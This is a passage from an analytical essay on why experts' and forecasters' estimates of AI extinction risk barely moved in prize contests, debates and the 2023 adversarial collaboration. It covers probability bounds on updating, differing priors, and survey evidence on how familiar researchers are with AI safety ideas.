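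Another reader pointed out that several academics had already written critical reviews of the reports Beckstead relied on, apparently without changing his mind. The reader argued that outside experts would be more willing to enter if they knew why those reviews had not persuaded him. Others replied that the reviews were more positive than the quotations suggested, and that some reviewers objected to the precision of the estimates without giving different ones.

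A critic also argued that the thresholds gave someone with evidence on both sides a reason to present only one, since the other would move Beckstead back toward where he started. The critic proposed paying for every shift in proportion to its size, so that authors could profit from presenting both sides.

FTX filed for bankruptcy before the competition closed, the Future Fund's staff resigned, and Beckstead wrote that the prizes were very unlikely to be paid, so nobody found out whether the competition would have worked.

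### Open Philanthropy's contest

Open Philanthropy, which funded the 2023 collaboration and is now called Coefficient Giving, launched a smaller replacement contest in March 2023. It offered six prizes worth $225,000 in total for essays on whether AGI would arrive by 2043 or on the risk of catastrophe if AGI arrives by 2070. Open Philanthropy (2023) reported that its judges' probabilities ranged from about 10% to 45% on the first question and from about 5% to 50% on the second. It kept the judges' names secret so that entrants would not write for one person.

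An essay could win this contest by moving a judge's central estimate, by changing how a judge spread probability over the possibilities, or by identifying a crux to guide further research. The contest set no prize amount for a specific change in belief. Changing judges' beliefs counted for 67% of the score and clarifying the underlying concepts for 33%, so judges could reward an essay that changed none of their probabilities.

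All the judges were foundation staff, which some readers disliked. David Thorstad, a philosopher, argued that a panel with a wider range of views would be less prone to groupthink. An organizer shared that worry but replied that the aim was to update the foundation's own thinking, which outsiders would find hard to represent. Staff are the right judges of whether arguments change a funder's mind, but a more varied panel would have been better placed to judge whether the winning arguments are any good.

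The contest drew 135 entries. *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023) lists the winning essays, most of which argued for less concern about AI risk. One first prize went to an essay arguing that interest rates would be higher if financial markets expected transformative AI within 30 years. The other went to an essay arguing that human evolution is no evidence that AI's capabilities will suddenly outpace its alignment.

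Schukraft also announced a separate $75,000 award for the write-up of the 2022 forecasting tournament, more than any essay received. He called the tournament's results "the best recent challenge to our AI worldview". Its participants had mostly failed to persuade each other, but an outsider could still learn from how low well-informed forecasters with good records put the risk.

Some readers of Open Philanthropy's 2023 announcement took the choice of winners as a sign that the foundation had become less worried, and one was upset about it. Schukraft replied in the comments that he wouldn't interpret the entries as "collectively moving our views a ton", even among the judges. The contest was meant to find the best challenges to the foundation's views, so the winners were unsurprisingly more skeptical than the staff. Readers then asked which essays had changed which estimates, but the foundation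 does not seem to have published any figures. The judges had stated their probabilities at the start, so they could easily have stated them again at the end.

### Who moved, and by how much

| Group | Reported change | When measured | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard audience | 39% changed range; mean up 6.4 points | Same evening | A control group and a later survey |
| Munk Debate audience | Net swing of 3 or 4 points toward "no threat" | By email after the debate | The number of voters and their individual changes |
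| Interviewed AI researchers | 51% reported a lasting effect on beliefs, 15% a new action | 5–6 months later | Which beliefs changed, and in which direction |
| Future Fund | None | Never | A completed competition |
| Open Philanthropy judges | Not "a ton" | After the contest | Probabilities from after the contest |

Of these groups, we can directly compare only the Harvard audience with the 2023 collaboration. The audience's mean rose 6.4 points in an hour, while the concerned group's fell 4.6 points in eight weeks. In log-odds, the changes are almost the same size (0.26 and 0.24).

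The share of people who changed their answer is more revealing, but the answer formats have to match. On the Harvard survey's seven ranges, none of the collaboration's 11 skeptics would have changed their answer. Four or five of the 11 concerned participants would have chosen a lower range, depending on which range includes exactly 20%, and none a higher one. That is about a fifth of the 22 participants, roughly half the share of the Harvard audience that changed their answer.

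It is also about the same share as among Harvard's self-described experts, where two out of ten changed their answer, both downward. With numbers this small, the match could easily be a coincidence, but it suggests that the collaboration's participants were not unusually stubborn for people who already knew the arguments, and that most of the difference between them and the audience came from the audience's newcomers.

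The interviews are the only evidence here that a conversation about AI risk can still affect people months later. A follow-up with probability questions, like those in the Harvard survey, would have shown whether the researchers who reported a lasting effect had become more or less worried.

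## Why beliefs moved so little

Harvard listeners who knew a little about AI risk raised their estimates by an average of 12 percentage points in one evening. The skeptics in the 2023 collaboration spent eight weeks on the subject, and their estimates stayed close to 0.1%. Even a skeptic who reasoned perfectly would have expected to stay that close, so the small change does not by itself show that something stopped them from learning.

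### How far a coherent forecaster can expect to move

A coherent forecaster's estimates obey the rules of probability, so her estimate today must equal the average of the estimates she might hold later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. A skeptic who puts the risk at 0.1% can therefore assign at most a 10% chance to later raising her estimate to 1%.

Let *q* be the chance she gives to her later estimate being *r* or more. The futures where it is contribute at least *q* × *r* to the average. The other futures contribute at least zero, because probabilities can't be negative. So *p* is at least *q* × *r*, which means *q* is at most *p*/*r*. If *p* is 0.1% and *r* is 1%, *q* is at most 10%.

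The limit also covers estimates that reach 1% and later fall back. If she froze her estimate the first time it reached 1%, the average of her possible final estimates would still be 0.1%, so the same calculation applies. In practice her chance should be below 10%, because it could equal 10% only if her estimate dropped to zero in every future where it didn't reach 1%.

On the best shared crux, the dangerous capabilities finding, the skeptics were well below this limit. The finding would have raised their median estimate to 1%. They could coherently have given the finding a 10% chance of occurring, but they gave it only 1%. The limit therefore can't explain why they thought the finding so unlikely.

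The bound restricts the concerned group much less. Someone at 25% could coherently expect a 75% chance of falling to 1% and a 25% chance of rising to 97%. So the bound helps explain why the skeptics hardly moved in percentage points, but it does not require the concerned participants to stay near 25%.

A coherent forecaster can think their forecast is more likely to fall than to rise, as long as the possible rise is large enough to offset the likelier fall. The direction of people's changes therefore can't show whether they were coherent. Five skeptics raised their forecasts and four lowered them, while all six concerned participants who changed their forecasts lowered them, but they had all heard the same surprising news about regulation.

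The 10% limit applies only to the skeptic's own expectations. Suppose a concerned participant starts at 25% but agrees with her about how strongly any piece of evidence would count. That participant thinks alarming evidence is more likely to turn up, and so could give up to a 32% chance that the skeptic reaches 1%. The concerned group could therefore reasonably be surprised by how little the skeptics moved, even if the skeptics were not.

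The Forecasting Research Institute makes the related argument that if a single question were likely to remove most of a large disagreement between two people, they would already disagree less. This is a sensible rule of thumb, but the rules of probability don't require it. Alice and Bob, the invented pair who disagreed about whether AGI was coming, would agree completely if it arrived. They disagree now because each is nearly certain of a different answer.

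None of this explains why one group started at 0.1% and the other at 25%, because the arithmetic works the same way from any starting estimate.

### Why Aumann's theorem doesn't apply

Robert Aumann's 1976 agreement theorem rules out this kind of standing disagreement between ideally rational people who share priors and whose current estimates are common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, a paper on decisions that any one member of a group can make alone, adds that their rationality must be common knowledge too.

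Suppose two doctors each think there is a 50% chance that a patient has a disease, and each runs an independent test. The first doctor's result is four times as likely if the patient has the disease, so she goes to 80%. The second doctor's result is half as likely if the patient has it, so he goes to 33%. Once they share these probabilities, each can work out how strong the other's evidence is. The two results together give odds of 2 to 1 that the patient has the disease, so both doctors end at 67%.

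Now suppose the second doctor had started at 1%. After they share their results, she is at 67% again, but he is only at 2%. They have the same evidence, but the gap between them in log-odds is 4.6, as it was before either test.

The skeptics and the concerned participants seem to have started with different ideas about what normally happens when something new and powerful arrives, and no shared evidence could remove that difference.

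The condition about rationality also fails. Rosenberg and colleagues observe that the two groups largely did not trust each other's analyses. Blake, a skeptic, thought the concerned participants spent too much time among people who agreed with them, inventing disasters from theory. The second doctor can learn from hearing "80%" only if he trusts the first doctor to read her test correctly. Similarly, if Blake thinks a forecast of 25% comes from bad reasoning, he learns very little about AI from it.

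The participants came closer to meeting the common knowledge condition, since they spent weeks discussing their forecasts. But *The Unilateralist's Curse* notes that it can be hard to make people's honest probabilities common knowledge, and some of the skeptics' lowest numbers probably didn't reflect precise beliefs.

Different priors aren't a complete explanation either. If the groups had differed only in their priors, shared evidence should have moved both in the same direction and by the same amount in log-odds, but their medians moved in opposite directions. Some participants were reacting to different things, such as news about regulation or a calculation of their own. People also disagreed about what the same event would mean. Explosive economic growth, for example, would have worried some and reassured others.

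### Evidence that arrives too early

Events this decade may not reveal much about the end of the century. If so, questions about 2030 should make weak cruxes, and questions about later dates should make stronger ones. The results fit both predictions. The best shared crux for 2030 would bring the median pair about one percentage point closer, and the concerned experts in *Conditional Trees* expected to learn roughly ten times as much from questions about 2050 to 2070 as from questions about 2030.

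In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Ezra Karger said he was saddest about this result because he had hoped short-term disagreements would explain the long-term one. Rosenberg and colleagues trace the dispute mainly to four questions that will still be largely unresolved in 2030: how soon AI will far exceed human abilities, how often it will develop dangerous goals, whether killing everyone will remain difficult, and how well society will respond.

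Some pairs had much better cruxes than the median pair. Flint, a skeptic at 1.1%, and Riley, a concerned participant at 30%, could expect the dangerous capabilities question to remove 23% of their disagreement, as measured on the project's scale. Even this figure depends on whose probabilities we use, since Flint gave the finding a 1% chance and Riley gave it 55%. By Riley's probabilities, the average gap in percentage points would hardly change.

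The timing of the evidence doesn't explain why eight weeks of argument had so little effect, though it can explain why waiting until 2030 may not settle the dispute. The participants were free to discuss the whole century, and they did. The skeptics argued, for instance, that an AI could have a vast range of goals, few of which would require killing everyone. Blake asked who had ever tried to hunt down every last cockroach. The concerned participants answered that an AI could destroy people without hating them, as a side effect of taking the resources they depend on. Both sides understood these arguments, but they had no way to check what goals an AI far more capable than any in existence would have.

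### Would more time have helped?

Readers of the tournament results often blamed shallow engagement. If they were right, people should converge more when they argue for longer and with better opponents. The 2023 collaboration provided both, and its participants could summarize each other's main arguments, but they still converged very little. Within the project, the skeptics put in far more hours than the concerned group, yet their median moved much less in percentage points.

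Karger asked Rodriguez whether anyone thought the participants would have agreed after 1,000 hours, and said he knew of no evidence for it. Nobody has tried it, so there is no evidence against it either. The Forecasting Research Institute wonders whether people would do better if they met in person, worked together for longer or had researchers to help them. I expect that adding hours alone would have small effects, because the participants had enough time to hear the arguments, and most of those who changed their forecasts gave reasons unrelated to their opponents.

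### Chains of things going wrong, or going right

Teshi, a concerned participant, gave the clearest description of how the two groups reasoned. Skeptics tended to list the events that would all have to happen for humanity to die out, then multiply their probabilities. Teshi called this "default-success", because humanity survives if any one of those events doesn't happen. Many concerned participants instead listed what would have to happen for humanity to survive and multiplied those probabilities, which Teshi called "default-failure".

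The estimated risk can depend heavily on whether extinction or survival is treated as the outcome that requires several steps. If extinction takes five steps, and each has a 25% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the risk is about 0.1%. If survival takes three steps with a 91% chance each, the risk is about 25%. These numbers are invented, but they reproduce the two groups' starting medians, and none of the individual probabilities looks absurd.

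A coherent person should get the same estimate of the risk whether they list the steps to extinction or the steps to survival. In practice, people who list the steps to extinction may overlook other routes to it, and people who list the steps to survival may treat every failure as fatal. If each participant had used both methods, they might have noticed which of their own estimates they didn't really believe.

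Rosenberg and colleagues found this difference throughout the discussions. In the final survey, three skeptics named the long chain of steps as their main disagreement with the other group. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but the skeptics thought the extraordinary claim was that humans would be gone by 2100 after surviving for hundreds of thousands of years, while the concerned group thought it was that people could live safely alongside something much smarter than themselves.

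If these are general worldviews, they should also affect what people think about other subjects, and there is some evidence that they do. Karger said that people in the tournament who worried about one danger tended to worry about others. That would make sense if some people see the world as fragile and others see it as resilient. But the 2023 project did not measure worldviews separately from opinions about AI, so saying "they have different worldviews" may do little more than restate the disagreement.

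### Are multi-step arguments a bad habit?

The skeptics also trusted multi-step theoretical arguments less than the concerned group did. Blake thought that theories usually fail when tested against reality. Gus, another skeptic, distrusted thought experiments after discussing many of them at college.

A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's post replied that the concerned group may have relied on multi-step arguments only because their position required it, rather than because they like such arguments more than other people do. Nobody has ever built AGI, and no technology has ever wiped out humanity, so a skeptic can argue from that record alone. Anyone who expects the future to differ from the past has to explain why, and the explanation will usually have several steps.

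Another commenter accepted this but thought it didn't help the concerned group much, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong, even when people have no choice but to make them. The commenter said that if such an argument fails to persuade intelligent people with excellent forecasting records, that is a strong sign that it isn't good enough. They compared the situation to academic philosophy, which is full of arguments that look convincing to their supporters but never persuade the field.

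I think the first reply works as an explanation and the second as a warning, but the second overstates how much the failure to persuade shows. Forecasters build their track records on questions that resolve within a year or two, and several of the concerned participants also had good records of that kind. The skeptics' case also relies on theory, because anyone who multiplies the probabilities of five unprecedented steps has to estimate them without a direct precedent. And the concerned group had its own precedent, the extinction of large mammals after humans arrived. The two sides disagreed about which precedent was relevant, and looking at more history won't necessarily settle that.

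Researchers could test whether the difference is a general habit by asking people to judge multi-step arguments about unrelated subjects, such as economics or medicine, and checking whether the answers predict their views on AI. If the concerned participants trusted such arguments only when the subject was AI, that would look more like special pleading, as a third commenter suggested.

### Following trusted people

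If people mostly follow their peers, debating outsiders should have little effect on their beliefs until those peers change their minds. The crux scores fit this explanation, since each group expected to learn the most from a change of mind among people it already trusted.

Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that someone might follow their peers either to fit in or because they assume that people they trust must have learned something important if they changed their minds. The researchers consider the second reason more likely, and it would also be reasonable. But answers to the crux questions can't show which motive a person had, because both would lead to the same answer.

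The forecasts provide little evidence of conformity. The concerned group's estimates did move closer together over the eight weeks, but mainly because one participant's estimate fell from 60% to 30%, a change the participant attributed to the public reaction to AI. To test for conformity properly, researchers could tell randomly chosen participants that some of their peers had changed their minds, with or without the peers' reasons, and keep some of the new forecasts private. If people changed their forecasts only when their peers could see their answers, wanting to fit in would be the more likely motive.

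### Protecting a belief

Karger and colleagues offer a less flattering explanation for why beliefs moved so little in the tournament. Participants may have looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, and done so more freely because nobody would ever embarrass them by checking a forecast about 2100. The lack of movement would be more puzzling if they had been ideal reasoners weighing evidence about the distant future.

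Karger and colleagues report two findings in support of motivated reasoning, in which people judge evidence by whether they like its conclusion. People who strongly believed in AI risk made especially extreme forecasts about the long run but not the short run, and they overestimated how worried other people were about the long run. Both findings also fit an honest belief that AI will become dangerous in the middle of the century. Someone with that belief would give unremarkable forecasts for the next few years and alarming ones for 2100, and might well expect other people to find the same arguments convincing. Neither finding explains why the superforecasters didn't change their beliefs.

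One commenter argued that the concerned side has more reason to deceive itself. If AI safety researchers are right, they may be among the most important people in history, whereas a superforecaster loses very little by going from 0.1% to 2%. This is a fair worry, but any wish to feel important did not stop the concerned participants from being the ones who lowered their estimates in 2023, and nobody in the group raised theirs.

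Even people with a stake in a belief sometimes change it. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* builds on earlier experiments in which an AI chatbot gave believers in conspiracy theories evidence that addressed their particular reasons. Their belief fell substantially and stayed lower, though psychologists had often assumed that such people believe what they want to. The effect also appeared when participants thought the chatbot was a person.

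Research on political beliefs has found something similar. Bowes, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right, symmetry thesis, or rigidity-of-extremes*, showed Americans evidence for political claims and recorded how accurate they thought each claim was before and after. In the second of two studies, between 54% and 67% of participants moved toward the evidence, depending on the topic, and between 11% and 17% moved away from it. People with more extreme politics moved only slightly less, by at most about 1.5 points on a scale from −100 to 100 for each standard deviation of extremity.

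In these experiments, researchers could show people facts relevant to the claims. A chatbot can explain why a photograph from the Moon landing looks odd, but it can't show anyone what will happen in 2100. The experiments therefore make pure stubbornness a less likely explanation and suggest that the AI exercises may have lacked decisive evidence.

### People who had already made up their minds

The organizers of the 2023 collaboration chose people who disagreed strongly and who, in most cases, had already thought about AI risk. If this selection explains why beliefs moved so little, people newer to the subject should move more. Kestin and Soares found that estimates at the Harvard event rose most among people with little prior familiarity and did not rise among self-described experts. This is probably the best evidence for this explanation, although it comes from a single evening with few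 experts.

People may instead dismiss AI risk because they don't know the field's basic ideas. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning, most of them academics. About a tenth of the people emailed replied. Respondents rated how well they knew four ideas from AI safety, including instrumental convergence and scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people).

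| Concept | Never heard of it, or only heard of it | Know it fairly well or well |
|---|---|---|
| The AI alignment problem | 33% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight | 58% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% | 21% |

(Field's abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of instrumental convergence at all, but the detailed results show that this was the share who knew it at least fairly well.)

People who knew the concepts were more worried. For example, 41% of those less familiar with scalable oversight agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 15% of those who knew it well or fairly well. Field also found two clusters of respondents, those who saw AI as a controllable tool and those who saw it as an agent that may develop drives of its own. The same division appeared in the 2023 collaboration, where the skeptics gave more weight to futures in which AI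 remains a tool, like the internet.

But familiarity explains only a small part of the disagreement. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in people's answers. Causation may also run the other way, because people who worry about AI have more reason to learn the vocabulary. Much of the correlation may come from the roughly ten AI safety researchers in the sample, who were very familiar with the ideas and very worried.

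Field's survey included a more direct test. Each respondent read one of four passages, chosen at random, and rated nine statements about AI before and after. Three passages warned about advanced technology. They were by Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher; Bill Joy, a computer scientist; and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who described a vivid scenario. The fourth was an ordinary news article about AI that didn't mention existential risk. If ignorance of the arguments were the main obstacle, the warnings should have raised concern noticeably more than the news article did. Concern rose slightly overall, but the differences were too small to distinguish from chance.

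The passages took less than five minutes to read, and only 87 people got past that part of the survey, so the test could easily have missed a modest effect. Still, the result makes a lack of information look less important. Unfamiliarity with the arguments can't explain the views of the skeptics in the 2023 collaboration, who had read the main ones, questioned experts about them and could state them accurately.

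Field's result also counts slightly against the selection explanation. Many of these researchers were new to the ideas, and nobody had recruited them for extreme opinions, yet their beliefs barely changed. The Harvard newcomers' beliefs changed a lot, but they had an hour with a persuasive speaker, and they may have been unusually ready to agree because they had chosen to attend a talk about a book on human extinction.

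### Do people change their minds about other subjects?

If beliefs moved so little because of something specific to AI risk, adversarial collaborations on other subjects should change more minds. Scientists have used such collaborations for decades, often on questions that an experiment can answer.

Daniel Kahneman took part in several adversarial collaborations. One, with Thomas Gilovich and Victoria Medvec, examined whether people regret their actions more than their failures to act. The resulting 1998 paper is subtitled "A debate and partial resolution". Kahneman recommended the method in 2003, saying in a passage that Isch and colleagues quote that it would bring science closer to the ideal of a "cumulative social product". He was promising better shared knowledge, which is a more modest aim than getting one side to change its mind.

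Isch and colleagues found much the same when they questioned scholars. About a third reported a change of belief on either side. None said the results had favored the other side, and five complained that their adversary's views had not changed enough. An arbiter of several projects said that they had never seen anyone completely change their mind, and that the results had not justified doing so.

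One scholar did describe a clear change. The scholar's team discovered that a choice in its own analysis was partly responsible for the conflict with a rival model. People can admit a specific, checkable mistake like this without giving up everything else they believe, but the AI collaboration produced very few such mistakes.

The comparison with the AI collaboration is rough because the questions differed. Excluding the typo, 15 of its 22 participants changed their forecasts, a much higher share than the scientists' third. But only three moved toward the other side for reasons connected with the project, and by that count the AI participants look less flexible than the scientists.

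The political rigidity study shows how people can keep disagreeing when they all accept the data. The researchers disagreed about whether conservatives are especially resistant to evidence, whether extremists on both sides are, or whether all political groups are about equally resistant. They considered 44 ways to measure rigidity but unanimously approved only one, which was how far people update their beliefs when they see evidence. Conservatives and extremists were more rigid, but the effects were very small.

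Bowes and colleagues agreed on the size and direction of these effects. But they had deliberately not decided in advance how large an effect would have to be to matter, and they acknowledged that proponents of rival theories could each read the results as supporting their own. They concluded that researchers, "including us", may need to update their beliefs, but this doesn't show whose beliefs changed or by how much.

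Testing theories of consciousness presents a different difficulty. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* describes an experiment from INTREPID, an adversarial collaboration between supporters of several such theories. The theories are meant to explain rather different things, so an experiment that directly tests one may have little to do with another. Supporters of the second theory may have to add assumptions to make any prediction, and they won't have much confidence in it. If the prediction fails, they can reasonably blame the assumptions and keep the theory.

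The questions about 2030 had the same weakness. No theory of how AI might cause extinction by 2100 clearly predicts what an evaluator will find by 2030, so either side could explain away an unwelcome answer without being dishonest.

A more encouraging case is *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, June 2026), which brought together two camps that disagreed about why people overestimate the share of minority faces in a picture. They disputed whether people overestimate even more when the faces belong to a group that is also a minority in the viewer's own community. Language models extracted the competing claims from the earlier debate and proposed experiments, which the researchers then refined. The experiments varied the ethnicity of the minority faces and the ethnic makeup of the participants' communities.

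People generally overestimated the minority share, and more so when the group was also a minority where they lived. After the two camps saw the results, their confidence in the key hypotheses converged. Mellers and colleagues didn't compare their method with an ordinary collaboration, so the language models may not have caused the convergence. The important difference from the AI risk exercises is that both camps had helped design an experiment that directly tested the point in dispute, and they could see the results without waiting 77 years.

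People who disagree about other subjects don't reliably change their minds more than participants in the AI exercises did. They seem to do so when they can get a clear answer to the question that divides them, which the AI participants could not get.

### Which explanations have the most support?

Several of these explanations can be true at once because they are about different questions. The table ranks them by how well the evidence supports each one as a reason beliefs moved so little.

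| Explanation | Support | What it doesn't explain |
|---|---|---|
| A very low estimate leaves little room to expect a rise | Very strong, because it follows from the rules of probability | Why the groups started apart, or why the concerned group stayed near 25% |
| Available evidence says little about 2100 | Strong, from the crux scores and from the contrast with disputes that experiments can settle | Why people read the same evidence differently |
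| Different starting assumptions | Fairly strong, from what both groups wrote | Where the assumptions came from |
| Selection of people with settled views | Moderate, mainly from the Harvard audience | Why Field's less familiar researchers barely moved |
| Deference to peers | Suggestive | Whether people were learning from their peers or fitting in |
| Motivated reasoning | Suggestive, with innocent explanations available | Why the superforecasters didn't move |
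| Unfamiliarity with AI safety | Weak for the 2023 skeptics, stronger for the wider field | Why well-read skeptics stayed at 0.1% |
| Too little engagement or understanding | Weak | Why longer and better discussion made so little difference |

The order of the second and third rows is debatable. I put the lack of evidence higher because researchers' views did converge in the study of minority faces once the evidence was good enough, although those researchers may also have shared more assumptions to begin with.

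No study has isolated the effects of worldview, selection, peer influence or motivated reasoning. The 2023 collaboration combined all four. Its skeptics were mostly superforecasters, who know one another's methods, distrust long theoretical arguments and have reputations for accuracy to protect. The organizers had picked them partly for their low estimates. An experiment that varied only one of these factors would need many more than 22 people.

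Personality is another untested explanation. The Forecasting Research Institute noticed that the skeptics spent longer on each question, met more deadlines and answered more emails, which might mean they were more conscientious. Some early reviewers guessed that the concerned group was more open to new experiences. But nearly all the skeptics were superforecasters, and all had completed a four-month tournament with dozens of questions. Less conscientious people were unlikely to finish that tournament, whatever they thought about AI.
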